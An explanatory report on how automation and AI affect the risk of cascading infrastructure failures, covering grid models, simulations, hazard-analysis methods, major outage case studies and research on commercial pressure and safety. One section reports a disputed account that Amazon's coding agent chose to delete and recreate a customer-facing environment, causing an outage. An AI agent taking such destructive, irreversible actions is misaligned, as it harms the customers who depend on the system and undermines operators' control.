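These results come from *topological* models, which represent a network as nodes and the links between them. In most such models, a failure affects the adjacent nodes, but failures in a real power grid don't always spread that way. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) points out that the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles away. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) makes the related point that outages do spread between neighbours on a map of which outages influence which, but that this map is not the layout of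 the grid.

*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) measured how misleading the simpler models of a single grid can be. The study simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the number of generators each point could still reach with the size of the blackout in a model that calculated power flows. The correlation was 0.477 across all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that barely changed the connections caused very large blackouts.

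Such errors could lead an owner to protect the wrong substations. An earlier topological study argued that attacks on nodes carrying little power could do disproportionate damage. In the simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing the ten least busy nodes cut off an average of 5 percent of the load, whereas removing the ten busiest cut off 72 percent. However, they compared the simpler models with another simulation rather than with real blackouts. Their simulation includes the main physical laws that the simpler models leave out, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it simplifies the protection equipment and the operators' responses.

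Korkali and colleagues tested the claim about interdependence more directly, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They removed 5 percent of the nodes at random and varied how much of the grid had a communication link. In the purely topological version, more links made the system more fragile, as Buldyrev and colleagues had found. Korkali's team then added power flows and a communication network that reported overloads and sent commands to reduce supply or demand.

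| How the two networks affect each other | Effect of more communication links |
|---|---|
| Communications have reliable batteries and survive a power failure | More robust |
| The more load a place loses, the more likely its communications are to fail | More robust |
| Losing communications immediately shuts down the generators and loads at that place | More fragile |

The links helped in the first two versions because the control centre could stop an overload from spreading. They did harm only when a lost signal shut down working equipment, a design the researchers consider unrealistic. The invented water works would have this harmful design if a pump stopped when the network failed, instead of keeping its last safe setting.

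The Polish results are more relevant to real grids than those from random networks, but they depend on generous assumptions. The communication network was a copy of the grid's layout with a tenth of the links rewired, and the control centre always chose the best available action. A learned model there would sometimes choose badly, and the communication network would then transmit its mistakes.

### What AI could change

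*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advanced AI in infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, describes several new ways failures can spread, through shared models, shared data and automated decisions that affect one another. A map of cables and pipes would not show these connections, for example that sixty water works share one supplier's model. The survey is a qualitative synthesis of other work, so it can show that these routes are plausible but not how often failures spread this way.

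Automation can also leave operators less time to intervene. Dobson and Carreras used a one-hour gap between outages to separate one cascade from the next, because operators usually finish responding to an outage within an hour. If automated systems respond to one another within seconds, a cascade could pass through several stages before an operator has read the first alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen add that AI trained on past data may behave unpredictably in a cascade unlike any in that data. They offer no measurements, but their argument is consistent with the shortage of data on large blackouts.

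Identical building controllers could cause a large swing in demand. Suppose 20,000 buildings run the same software and each controls 50 kilowatts of heating. If a faulty price signal makes them all switch on together, demand jumps by 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large power station. The N-1 test might never include this event, because no single building is an important element and the software isn't on the list of elements to test. Switching the heating on at random times over half an hour would limit the rise to about 33 MW a minute.

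### RAND's simulated grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when only some of the companies on a grid have AI. The RAND working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, adapts an existing game in which generating companies choose how much power to produce and "aggregators" choose how much customer demand to take on. Each player's payoff depends on its own costs or revenue, with a large penalty for everyone if total supply and demand don't match.

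At each step, the program picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a network fault has cut that player off. The chance that the player selects an option with payoff u is proportional to e^(Tu), where T is a fixed number. Players therefore usually choose well but occasionally badly, and a higher T makes bad choices rarer.

The researchers gave some players one AI capability at a time: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications or a higher T. Without the wider choice, a player could consider only options close to its current one. They tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI players of each type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

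Only the wider choice did harm. The researchers measured performance by the players' combined payoff after penalties, and the best result was close to zero. The grid approached that level slowly with one AI player of each type, but with a few more it got there faster and stayed fairly stable. As the number rose further, more runs drifted towards a much worse level. In the researchers' version of the original game, that level was about −4.5 million, and no run that reached it recovered. The paper shows the drift in graphs but gives no count of the runs, and it is inconsistent about whether three or six AI players of each type worked best.

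The likely cause is that a player with every option available can make a very large mistake. The next player may be unable to correct it, because that player is the wrong type of company or can make only small changes. RAND's popular article about the work emphasises that players without AI struggled to respond. The working paper also describes these players as a buffer, because their own mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

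When the researchers restricted the AI players to nearby options too, the grid settled at a stable level of about −970,000, much better than −4.5 million but worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with one unrestricted AI player of each type. The restriction made the grid more stable but reduced its performance, and the paper suggests that a looser restriction might do better.

The simulation is weak evidence about real grids. It contained no learned model, since the "AI" players used the same formula as the other players but chose from a longer list of options. It had no power lines to overload, so no physical cascade could occur. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the results of the game they adapted, and they warn that their findings may not apply to other algorithms or systems.

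It does support limiting how far one automated decision can move the equipment. At the water works, the monitor could limit changes in the dose to 0.2 milligrams per litre every ten minutes. But raising the dose from 2 to 3 milligrams per litre when the river is muddy would then take 50 minutes, so the owner might allow faster increases than decreases.

### When every part works but the combination is unsafe

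Some accidents happen without any component failing, so a list of component failures would not include them. Suppose the operator at the water works raises the chlorine dose by hand because a flood is expected. The model detects more chlorine than usual and lowers the dose. Both actions are reasonable given the information available, but the town doesn't get the extra protection.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) looks for such cases. Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the experiment with 27 student programs, developed it. Analysts first agree on the harm to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could lead someone or something to give it. There are four basic ways for a command to be unsafe:

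| Unsafe command | Example at the water works |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The model doesn't raise the dose when the river turns muddy |
| Given when it does harm | The model lowers the dose when chlorine is already low |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dose rises after the muddy water has already left the plant |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator ends the extra dosing before the flood has passed |

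For the second row, an analyst would ask why the model might register enough chlorine when there is too little, and would soon identify the fouled sensor as a possible cause. Asking when MCAS would do harm by pushing the nose down similarly leads to a false angle-of-attack reading. Analysts can use STPA to ask such questions before a prototype exists, but it gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part. If nobody mentions that operators adjust the dose by hand before floods, the diagram may omit the conflict between those adjustments and the model.

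*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a related method for teams of people and AI. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they adapt a general list of failures to the job and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

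The list includes questions about how often the machine's output is acceptable and whether its errors follow a pattern. It also covers whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and whether the system reports its uncertainty and copes with unfamiliar conditions. Other questions are about whether people use the output as the designer intended, rely on it for the wrong purpose or ignore it.

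The example is an invented airport where AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the controller must decide where to fit it into the queue. A real event in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier while the controller was handling a heavy and complex workload.

In the invented case, the AI's recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. Tracing the incomprehensible recommendation forward to its effects shows that the controller may start ignoring the system or may follow it without understanding it. Tracing it back gives two possible causes: the situation is at the edge of what the designers planned for, or small changes in the data keep reordering the queue.

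Each cause needs a different remedy. The system could warn the controller when conditions approach the limits it was designed for, although Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to detect. To stop constant reordering, designers could make the system keep its recommendation until another is better by a set margin, such as two minutes of total delay. Managers could watch for controllers who accept nearly all or almost none of the system's recommendations.

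The example shows how to use the method but not how many real failures it would find. A fair test would give analysts a system's design from before an accident, without telling them what happened, and check whether their list of possible failures included the events that followed. It should also count the false leads, since a list of 2,000 might include the right failure and still be of little use.

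The worked example also covers only one controller and one airport. Suppose a storm closes a runway and five nearby airports use the same scheduling system. Each copy of the system might recommend sending aircraft to the same sixth airport, and each recommendation could look sensible to the controller who received it. Analysts would have to draw all six airports in one diagram to find that problem.

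## What do large outages show about automation?

Unlike diagrams and simulations, reports on real outages record how a failure actually spread, sometimes to the second. Six well-documented cases between 2003 and 2025 affected power grids, computing services that other infrastructure depends on, and city streets. Most of the automation that failed was conventional software. Two of the cases involved learned models, but the published explanations do not attribute either failure to a model's wrong prediction.

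### A control room that lost its alarms

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the northern United States and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had stopped working.

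FirstEnergy's control software collected measurements from the grid and raised an alarm when a line tripped or a reading passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data queued behind it. Most of the other software kept working, so operators could still have checked each line by going through their screens. They saw no reason to, because they were getting no alarms, just as they would have if nothing were wrong.

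When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line.

Automatic messages alerted the computer support staff to both server failures, but the staff didn't tell the operators. The support staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving. The support staff didn't learn that the alarms weren't working until 15:42, when an operator told them.

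By then FirstEnergy had lost three high-voltage lines in 36 minutes. Each had touched a tree that had grown too tall, the first while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring company, AEP, had phoned as early as 14:32 about a brief trip on one of them, but the FirstEnergy operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report. MISO, the regional organisation responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, couldn't see the danger either. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had stopped working properly because it lacked up-to-date information on lines elsewhere in the region.

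Another line tripped at 16:05:57. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 report by NERC, which writes North America's grid standards, concludes that after this the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the equipment in place. The operators therefore had an hour to act after they lost the first of the three lines.

According to NERC, operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have found the first outage on the displays they still had, and would have been more receptive to their neighbours' calls. Stopping the cascade would probably also have required cutting off customers. NERC found that disconnecting 2,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron after the third line tripped could have halted the cascade in northeastern Ohio. That is about 3 percent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost in the blackout. But FirstEnergy had no effective plan for doing this and had not adequately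 trained its operators to recognise such an emergency, so a warning about the alarms might not have been enough.

A simple technical fix is a small independent program that checks for a signal from the alarm program every minute and sounds its own alarm if none arrives. FirstEnergy had no such check, although its alarm program had failed before. The inquiry made 46 recommendations, topped by mandatory reliability rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The rules had been voluntary until then.

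### A blackout that left no time to act

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, the blackout cut off all demand on the mainland grid, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, and restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The official *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, describes it as the first European blackout in which generators disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high.

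Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators and other equipment can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. That day several things reduced absorption or lightened the load on the lines:

- Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell quickly, so did their absorption.
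- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for that.
- Spanish and French grid staff had followed an agreed procedure to calm oscillations in the power flow. It worked, but it left some lines carrying less power and raised the voltage, though still within limits.

Operators could lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they had to do this manually. They had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. The rest took too long to switch on.

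Protection systems made the problem worse by disconnecting generators when the voltage got too high. A disconnected generator stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and trips the next one. At 12:32:57 plants supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 MW, and a second after that several provinces lost another 928 MW. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. An automatic defence scheme cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

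No operator could have managed that sequence in 24 seconds. The time to act was earlier, after the voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, so the Spanish limit was close to the voltage at which plants disconnect. A Spanish operator could therefore see a reading within limits when the grid was close to danger. A display of the remaining margin would have been more informative, but the margin would have been hard to calculate accurately because many plants' protection settings did not match the requirements.

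The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The recommendations include faster voltage control by generators, better protection settings and a defence scheme that can respond to rapid voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the solutions as already technically available. The panel's 49 members included staff of the affected grid companies, but experts from two unaffected companies led it. The panel did not assign liability.

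The panel's explanation does not involve a learned model. The N-1 rule gave little protection because it covers the loss of one element, but here many plants reacted to the same condition in the same way.

### One bad file on every machine

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update that made Windows crash, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems crashed and restarted repeatedly.

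The update was a small file of instructions for detecting a new kind of attack. According to The Hacker News (2024), CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch involving 21 inputs. The tool that checked the file before release assumed one set of inputs, but the program that read it on customers' machines received another. That program then tried to read memory it was not allowed to use, and Windows crashed. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike lacked a test that would have caught the mismatch.

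A company with two Windows servers had redundancy, but the same file could stop both if they both ran CrowdStrike's software. Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they don't use that file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A company whose backup ran Linux or macOS had enough diversity to prevent the file from stopping both its servers.

Customers' staff could see their computers crashing but could not have inspected the file beforehand. CrowdStrike could withdraw the file to protect machines that had not yet received it, but this did little for those already stuck in a loop. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the affected type of software was back online after five days. After ten days the figure was about 99 percent, which is within the normal weekly variation. Trained staff and a practised recovery procedure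 could have shortened the recovery.

Releasing the file in stages would have prevented most of the damage. If a supplier sends a file to 1 percent of 8 million machines and waits an hour, a fault like this one crashes about 80,000 of them. With security software, though, staging leaves the other 99 percent unprotected against the new attack for that hour. CrowdStrike also promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the core of Windows.

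Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. From 11:20 UTC, visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) attributes this to a change in a database's permissions, which caused duplicate entries in a file that its bot detector uses. The detector is a learned model that scores how likely each visitor is to be an automated program, and the file lists the model's input features.

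The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in Cloudflare's network. The software that handled traffic crashed because the file exceeded its size limit, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). The limit was 200 features, according to *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), a summary of the company's report. The model made no wrong prediction, but learned models often need fresh data files, and each new file can spread an error to every machine at once.

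Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack that floods a network with requests, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*. They could fix the fault only after realising their mistake. Most traffic recovered by 14:30 and everything by 17:06. An error message naming the rejected file would probably have saved time. The outage would not have happened if the software had rejected the oversized file, kept using the last good one and alerted an engineer, because a website can run for a while without fresh bot scores.

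### Automation that erased an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, suffered a long outage in its northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service on which other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book. Automation frequently updates DynamoDB's entry to add capacity, spread traffic and remove broken equipment.

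According to AWS, the cause was a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when several processes finish in an unlucky order. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains that workers called enactors apply plans for the addresses, and a lock is supposed to stop them interfering with one another. Unusual delays in obtaining the lock caused three enactors to conflict and leave the entry empty. New connections to DynamoDB then failed, and the automation could not repair the entry by itself.

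Engineers restored the address manually at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began, according to Bellew (2025) in *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained*. The disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer. The system that manages the servers behind AWS's virtual machines had such a large backlog that it could barely make progress. Engineers began restarting parts of it at 4:14 a.m., and it recovered at 5:28 a.m. Customers still had trouble starting new virtual machines until late morning, and faulty health checks disrupted the equipment that spreads traffic between machines until 2:09 p.m., according to a timeline by Vonng.

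The first fault therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the outage. Better displays might have helped engineers find the missing address sooner, and practice restarting a backlogged system might have shortened the rest. AWS's customers could do little unless they had already arranged to run in another region. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage led engineers to discuss running in several regions or leaving public cloud services.

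AWS had designed the automation for resilience, but its software workers shared one address entry, and their combined actions could damage it. A simple monitor, like the one at the hypothetical water works, would probably have prevented the outage by blocking an empty entry for a service in use.

### Self-driving cars waiting for people

Waymo runs self-driving taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city's electricity customers. Fortune (2025) reports that traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections or in the middle of them. Other drivers had to steer around them, and Waymo suspended its service.

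Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asked remote staff for a "confirmation check" before crossing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The power cut caused a surge of these requests. Waymo had set up the confirmation process during early deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

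Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day, and a power cut raises demand to 30 a minute. The queue then grows by ten every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait five minutes, possibly in the middle of a crossing.

Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the people who serve as a fallback can handle only so many at once. Whatever makes one car request help can make hundreds do so at the same moment. The sixty water works that share one supplier's model could face the same problem if a regional flood led them all to phone the supplier on the same night.

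Waymo's driving software relies on learned models, but the company attributes the problem to its confirmation process, not to a model misreading a crossing. It says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo has since begun sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, and it plans to strengthen its emergency procedures. The update should reduce the queue, but more cars may also cross dark junctions without a person checking. The 7,000 figure offers some support for that choice, although Waymo itself decided what counted as success.

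Two academic experts on automation, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, told Reuters that companies with large fleets should need extra permits to show they can cope with large-scale failures. Koopman called the incident "a shot across the bow" and warned that stalled cars would have been a problem in an earthquake. Hundreds of stopped cars can block fire engines, even though stopping is often safe for a single car.

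### The dispute over Amazon's coding agent

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Standard's account of the report. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

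Amazon rejected the claim. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", which it said could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

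The two accounts differ more about responsibility than about events. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and badly set permissions may have let it. Both would then be causes, just as the stalled alarm program and the overgrown trees both were in 2003. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to make it. To find out, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions take destructive actions.

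Whoever is right, the practical remedy is to let an agent propose a deletion without permission to carry it out, and to have a second person approve it. Amazon has added "numerous safeguards" since the incidents, according to TechRadar.

### The American outages of November 2026

Several outages in the United States in November 2026 again raised the question of AI's role. On Thursday 12 November, a software bug left more than 80 percent of Microsoft 365's gateway servers unresponsive and disrupted email and other services for nearly 24 hours, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. Officials blamed a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas. In the following days, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures, which they blamed on a software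 bug, an update and routine maintenance.

None of these explanations names an AI system as the cause. The aviation agency had added AI tools to its systems days before the flights stopped, but their supplier, Air Space Intelligence, said its technology was not responsible (Sunnucks, 2026, *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*). The company said this on the day of the outage and had an interest in denying responsibility, so its statement doesn't replace an investigation.

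AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find security flaws in so many systems so quickly that companies have to rush to install fixes, often all at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports a similar view among experts, who also blame decades-old equipment. The mechanism is plausible, since more updates mean more chances for one to fail. If one update in 1,000 causes a serious outage, a company that goes from 50 updates a month to 200 should expect an outage every five months instead of every 20. But nobody has yet shown that hurried patching caused any of these outages. Delaying fixes would also leave known flaws open to attackers.

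Some commentators thought so many failures could not be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. The chance of six or more unrelated outages of this size in at least one week of a given year is about 3 percent if they average one a week, and about 58 percent if they average two.

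Rob Karas of CISA compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them only "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His count is better evidence than an impression from headlines, but it covers outages across the internet and does little to explain why several of that week's failures were so large.

### Which demands were unmet

The table lists the main requirement that was not met in each outage and the likely effect of meeting it. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun an outage with one thing changed.

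| Event | Was a learned model involved? | Main unmet demand | Likely effect of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | No | Transparency: operators didn't know that the alarms had failed | Could have stopped it if operators were also ready to cut off some customers |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | None in the official explanation | No single point of failure: many generators disconnected for the same reason | Automatic voltage control and better settings would probably have stopped it |
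| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | No, the file held detection instructions | No single point of failure: one file reached every machine | A staged release would have stopped most of it; practised recovery would have shortened it |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | No | No single point of failure: one address entry, with no check on changes | A monitor would probably have stopped it; practised restarts would have shortened it |
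| Cloudflare outage, 2025 | Yes, but the fault was in loading its data file | No single point of failure: optional software could stop all traffic | Falling back to the last good file would probably have stopped it |
| Stalled Waymo cars, 2025 | Yes, but Waymo blames the confirmation process | No single point of failure: many cars depended on one group of people | More capacity or fewer requests would have reduced and shortened the stalls |
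| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, but its role is disputed | No single point of failure: one set of permissions allowed a deletion | A second approval would probably have stopped it |
| US flight stoppage, 2026 | None in the official explanation | Apparently no single point of failure: one router | Unclear without a full investigation |

Most cases in the table fall under the third demand, partly because large outages are the ones that become known. An outage rarely becomes large unless many people depend on something that fails, so large outages nearly always involve a shared component. Poor displays and weak training may cause many smaller failures that go unlisted. The table therefore doesn't show that owners should spend their whole safety budget on backups.

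Iberia also fits its row imperfectly. No single generator was indispensable, and the weakness was that so many of them responded alike.

Transparency and training matter more for how long an outage lasts. FirstEnergy's operators lost an hour and a half because their alarms did not sound, and Cloudflare's engineers lost time because they misdiagnosed the problem. At AWS, most of the disruption came after engineers had corrected the first fault. Drills that end when the trainee finds the cause would leave out the work that remains after the first fix.

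### Why these cases give no failure rates

Companies and governments mostly investigate large outages. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. The Cost Explorer interruption led to no public report, and outsiders know about it because people spoke to a newspaper. When an operator rejects a bad recommendation, or a monitor disconnects a model in time to prevent an outage, there is usually no public record.

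Comparing the reliability of different kinds of automation also requires knowing how much each is used. Most of the automation that failed in these outages was conventional, but so is most automation in service. If learned models made up 2 percent of the automation and caused 10 percent of the outages, they would be about five times as failure-prone as the rest, even though conventional software caused the other 90 percent. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is the closest to a record of use in any of these cases, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times cars stalled at them.

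How an outage is explained can depend on who investigates it. CrowdStrike, AWS, Cloudflare and Waymo all investigated themselves. They had the best access to the evidence, and the technical detail they published is hard for outsiders to fault, but they also had reasons to stop at a bug or an outdated process. In 2004, NERC went further by looking for the decisions that had left a stalled program unmonitored and a tree uncut. It refused to list the program or the tree itself as a cause.

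Reliable rates would require owners to record how long each automated system runs and every time it hands over to a fallback or a person overrules it, even when nothing else goes wrong. If sixty water works kept these records in the same format, they could compare nights when the model was in use with nights on the fallback. They would learn something about the model's failures long before a failure was serious enough to prompt an inquiry.

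## Does commercial pressure make operations less safe?

An outage report can show which file or relay failed, but rarely whether a budget cut three years earlier contributed. Economists have therefore looked for the effects of commercial pressure by comparing many companies, with mixed results. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, at least among smaller carriers, and workers were injured more often at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts. But American nuclear plants showed no decline in safety after utilities sold them to companies that sell power in competitive markets.

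### How practice drifts towards the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) gives an influential account of how pressure could cause harm. He pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe operation. People have some freedom in how they do a job, so they keep trying small variations. Managers push towards cheaper ways of working, and staff tend to prefer ways that take less effort. Together, these pressures move work away from bankruptcy and unbearable workload and towards the limit of safe operation.

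People may not notice the drift, because hazardous plants have several layers of defence. If one layer lapses, the others still work and nothing visible happens, while the saving shows up in the accounts at once.

At the invented water works, suppose the chlorine sensor fouls once every five years on average. Hand sampling on every shift catches the fault in time in 99 percent of cases, and sampling twice a week catches it in 80 percent. Cutting the samples raises the rate of harm from once in 500 years to once in 25. The manager who made the cut still has an 82 percent chance of seeing no harm in the next five years, compared with 99 percent before. Five years without harm would be likely under either schedule, even though they would feel like proof that the extra samples were unnecessary.

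The safe limit for one person also depends on what others have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Trucks carried excess loads, there were too many passengers, operations managers pushed to save time, and the ship had moved to a harbour where the crew docked differently. Different people made these decisions, and none could easily see the whole situation. Rasmussen argues that preventing the final mistake in such a case only postpones the accident, because some other ordinary variation would set it off later.

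He is also sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the limits visible and let people practise working near them. At the water works, a screen showing how close the dose was to the lowest safe level would do part of this.

Rasmussen drew his evidence from accident and court reports, including those on Bhopal and Chernobyl. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that his account is consistent, but not how often real companies drift.

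### Why accident reports aren't enough

Investigators who look for commercial pressure after an accident will usually find some, because most companies have budgets and deadlines. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are under heavy pressure, and one in ten has a serious accident whether or not it is under pressure. Investigators would find pressure at eight of the ten companies that had accidents, even though pressure caused none of the accidents. Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock, but managers of programmes that ended well may have kept one too.

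A better test measures pressure before anything goes wrong, in the same way at companies with and without accidents. It counts harm per flight or per worker, so that large companies don't look dangerous just because they are large. Ideally it also compares each company with itself over time, since poor managers might both lose money and neglect safety. It should use a measure of harm that companies can't easily hide.

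### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, comes close to this standard with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured financial health by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin, because an accident can itself reduce the current year's profit. Her model has the form

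expected accidents = flights × e^(a + b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of international flights, operations in Alaska, and the year. The estimate of b was −0.97, so an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, could expect about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

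The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.54, so it just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That is good evidence against the explanation that the link exists simply because some airlines have better managers, who are good at both profit and safety.

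The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines and close to zero among the largest, although the accident data were too sparse to rule out chance. Rose then used *incidents*, hazardous events that stop short of an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher margins were associated with more reports at large ones. Incidents are a weaker measure, however, because a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one.

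Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that FAA inspections leave them less freedom to cut back. Her data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Companies close to their targets

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, he found instead that accident risk was highest when an airline was performing very close to its financial target. For every 10 percent that its results differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

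Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. He doubts that managers consciously sacrifice safety to meet a target. An airline far above its target has no need to take extra risks, and one far below it would gain little from them.

Rose's model puts an airline in deep financial trouble at high risk, while Madsen's puts it at lower risk. The difference may come partly from what they measured. Rose used the profit margin itself, while Madsen compared each airline with its own recent performance, so in his study an airline could lose money and still be close to its target.

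People in the same company may also respond differently to commercial pressure. According to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones*, the researcher Greve found that when profits are low, top managers become more cautious about which aircraft to buy, because an accident could put the company out of business. Greve adds that people lower down, who don't see all the safety consequences, may still cut costs elsewhere.

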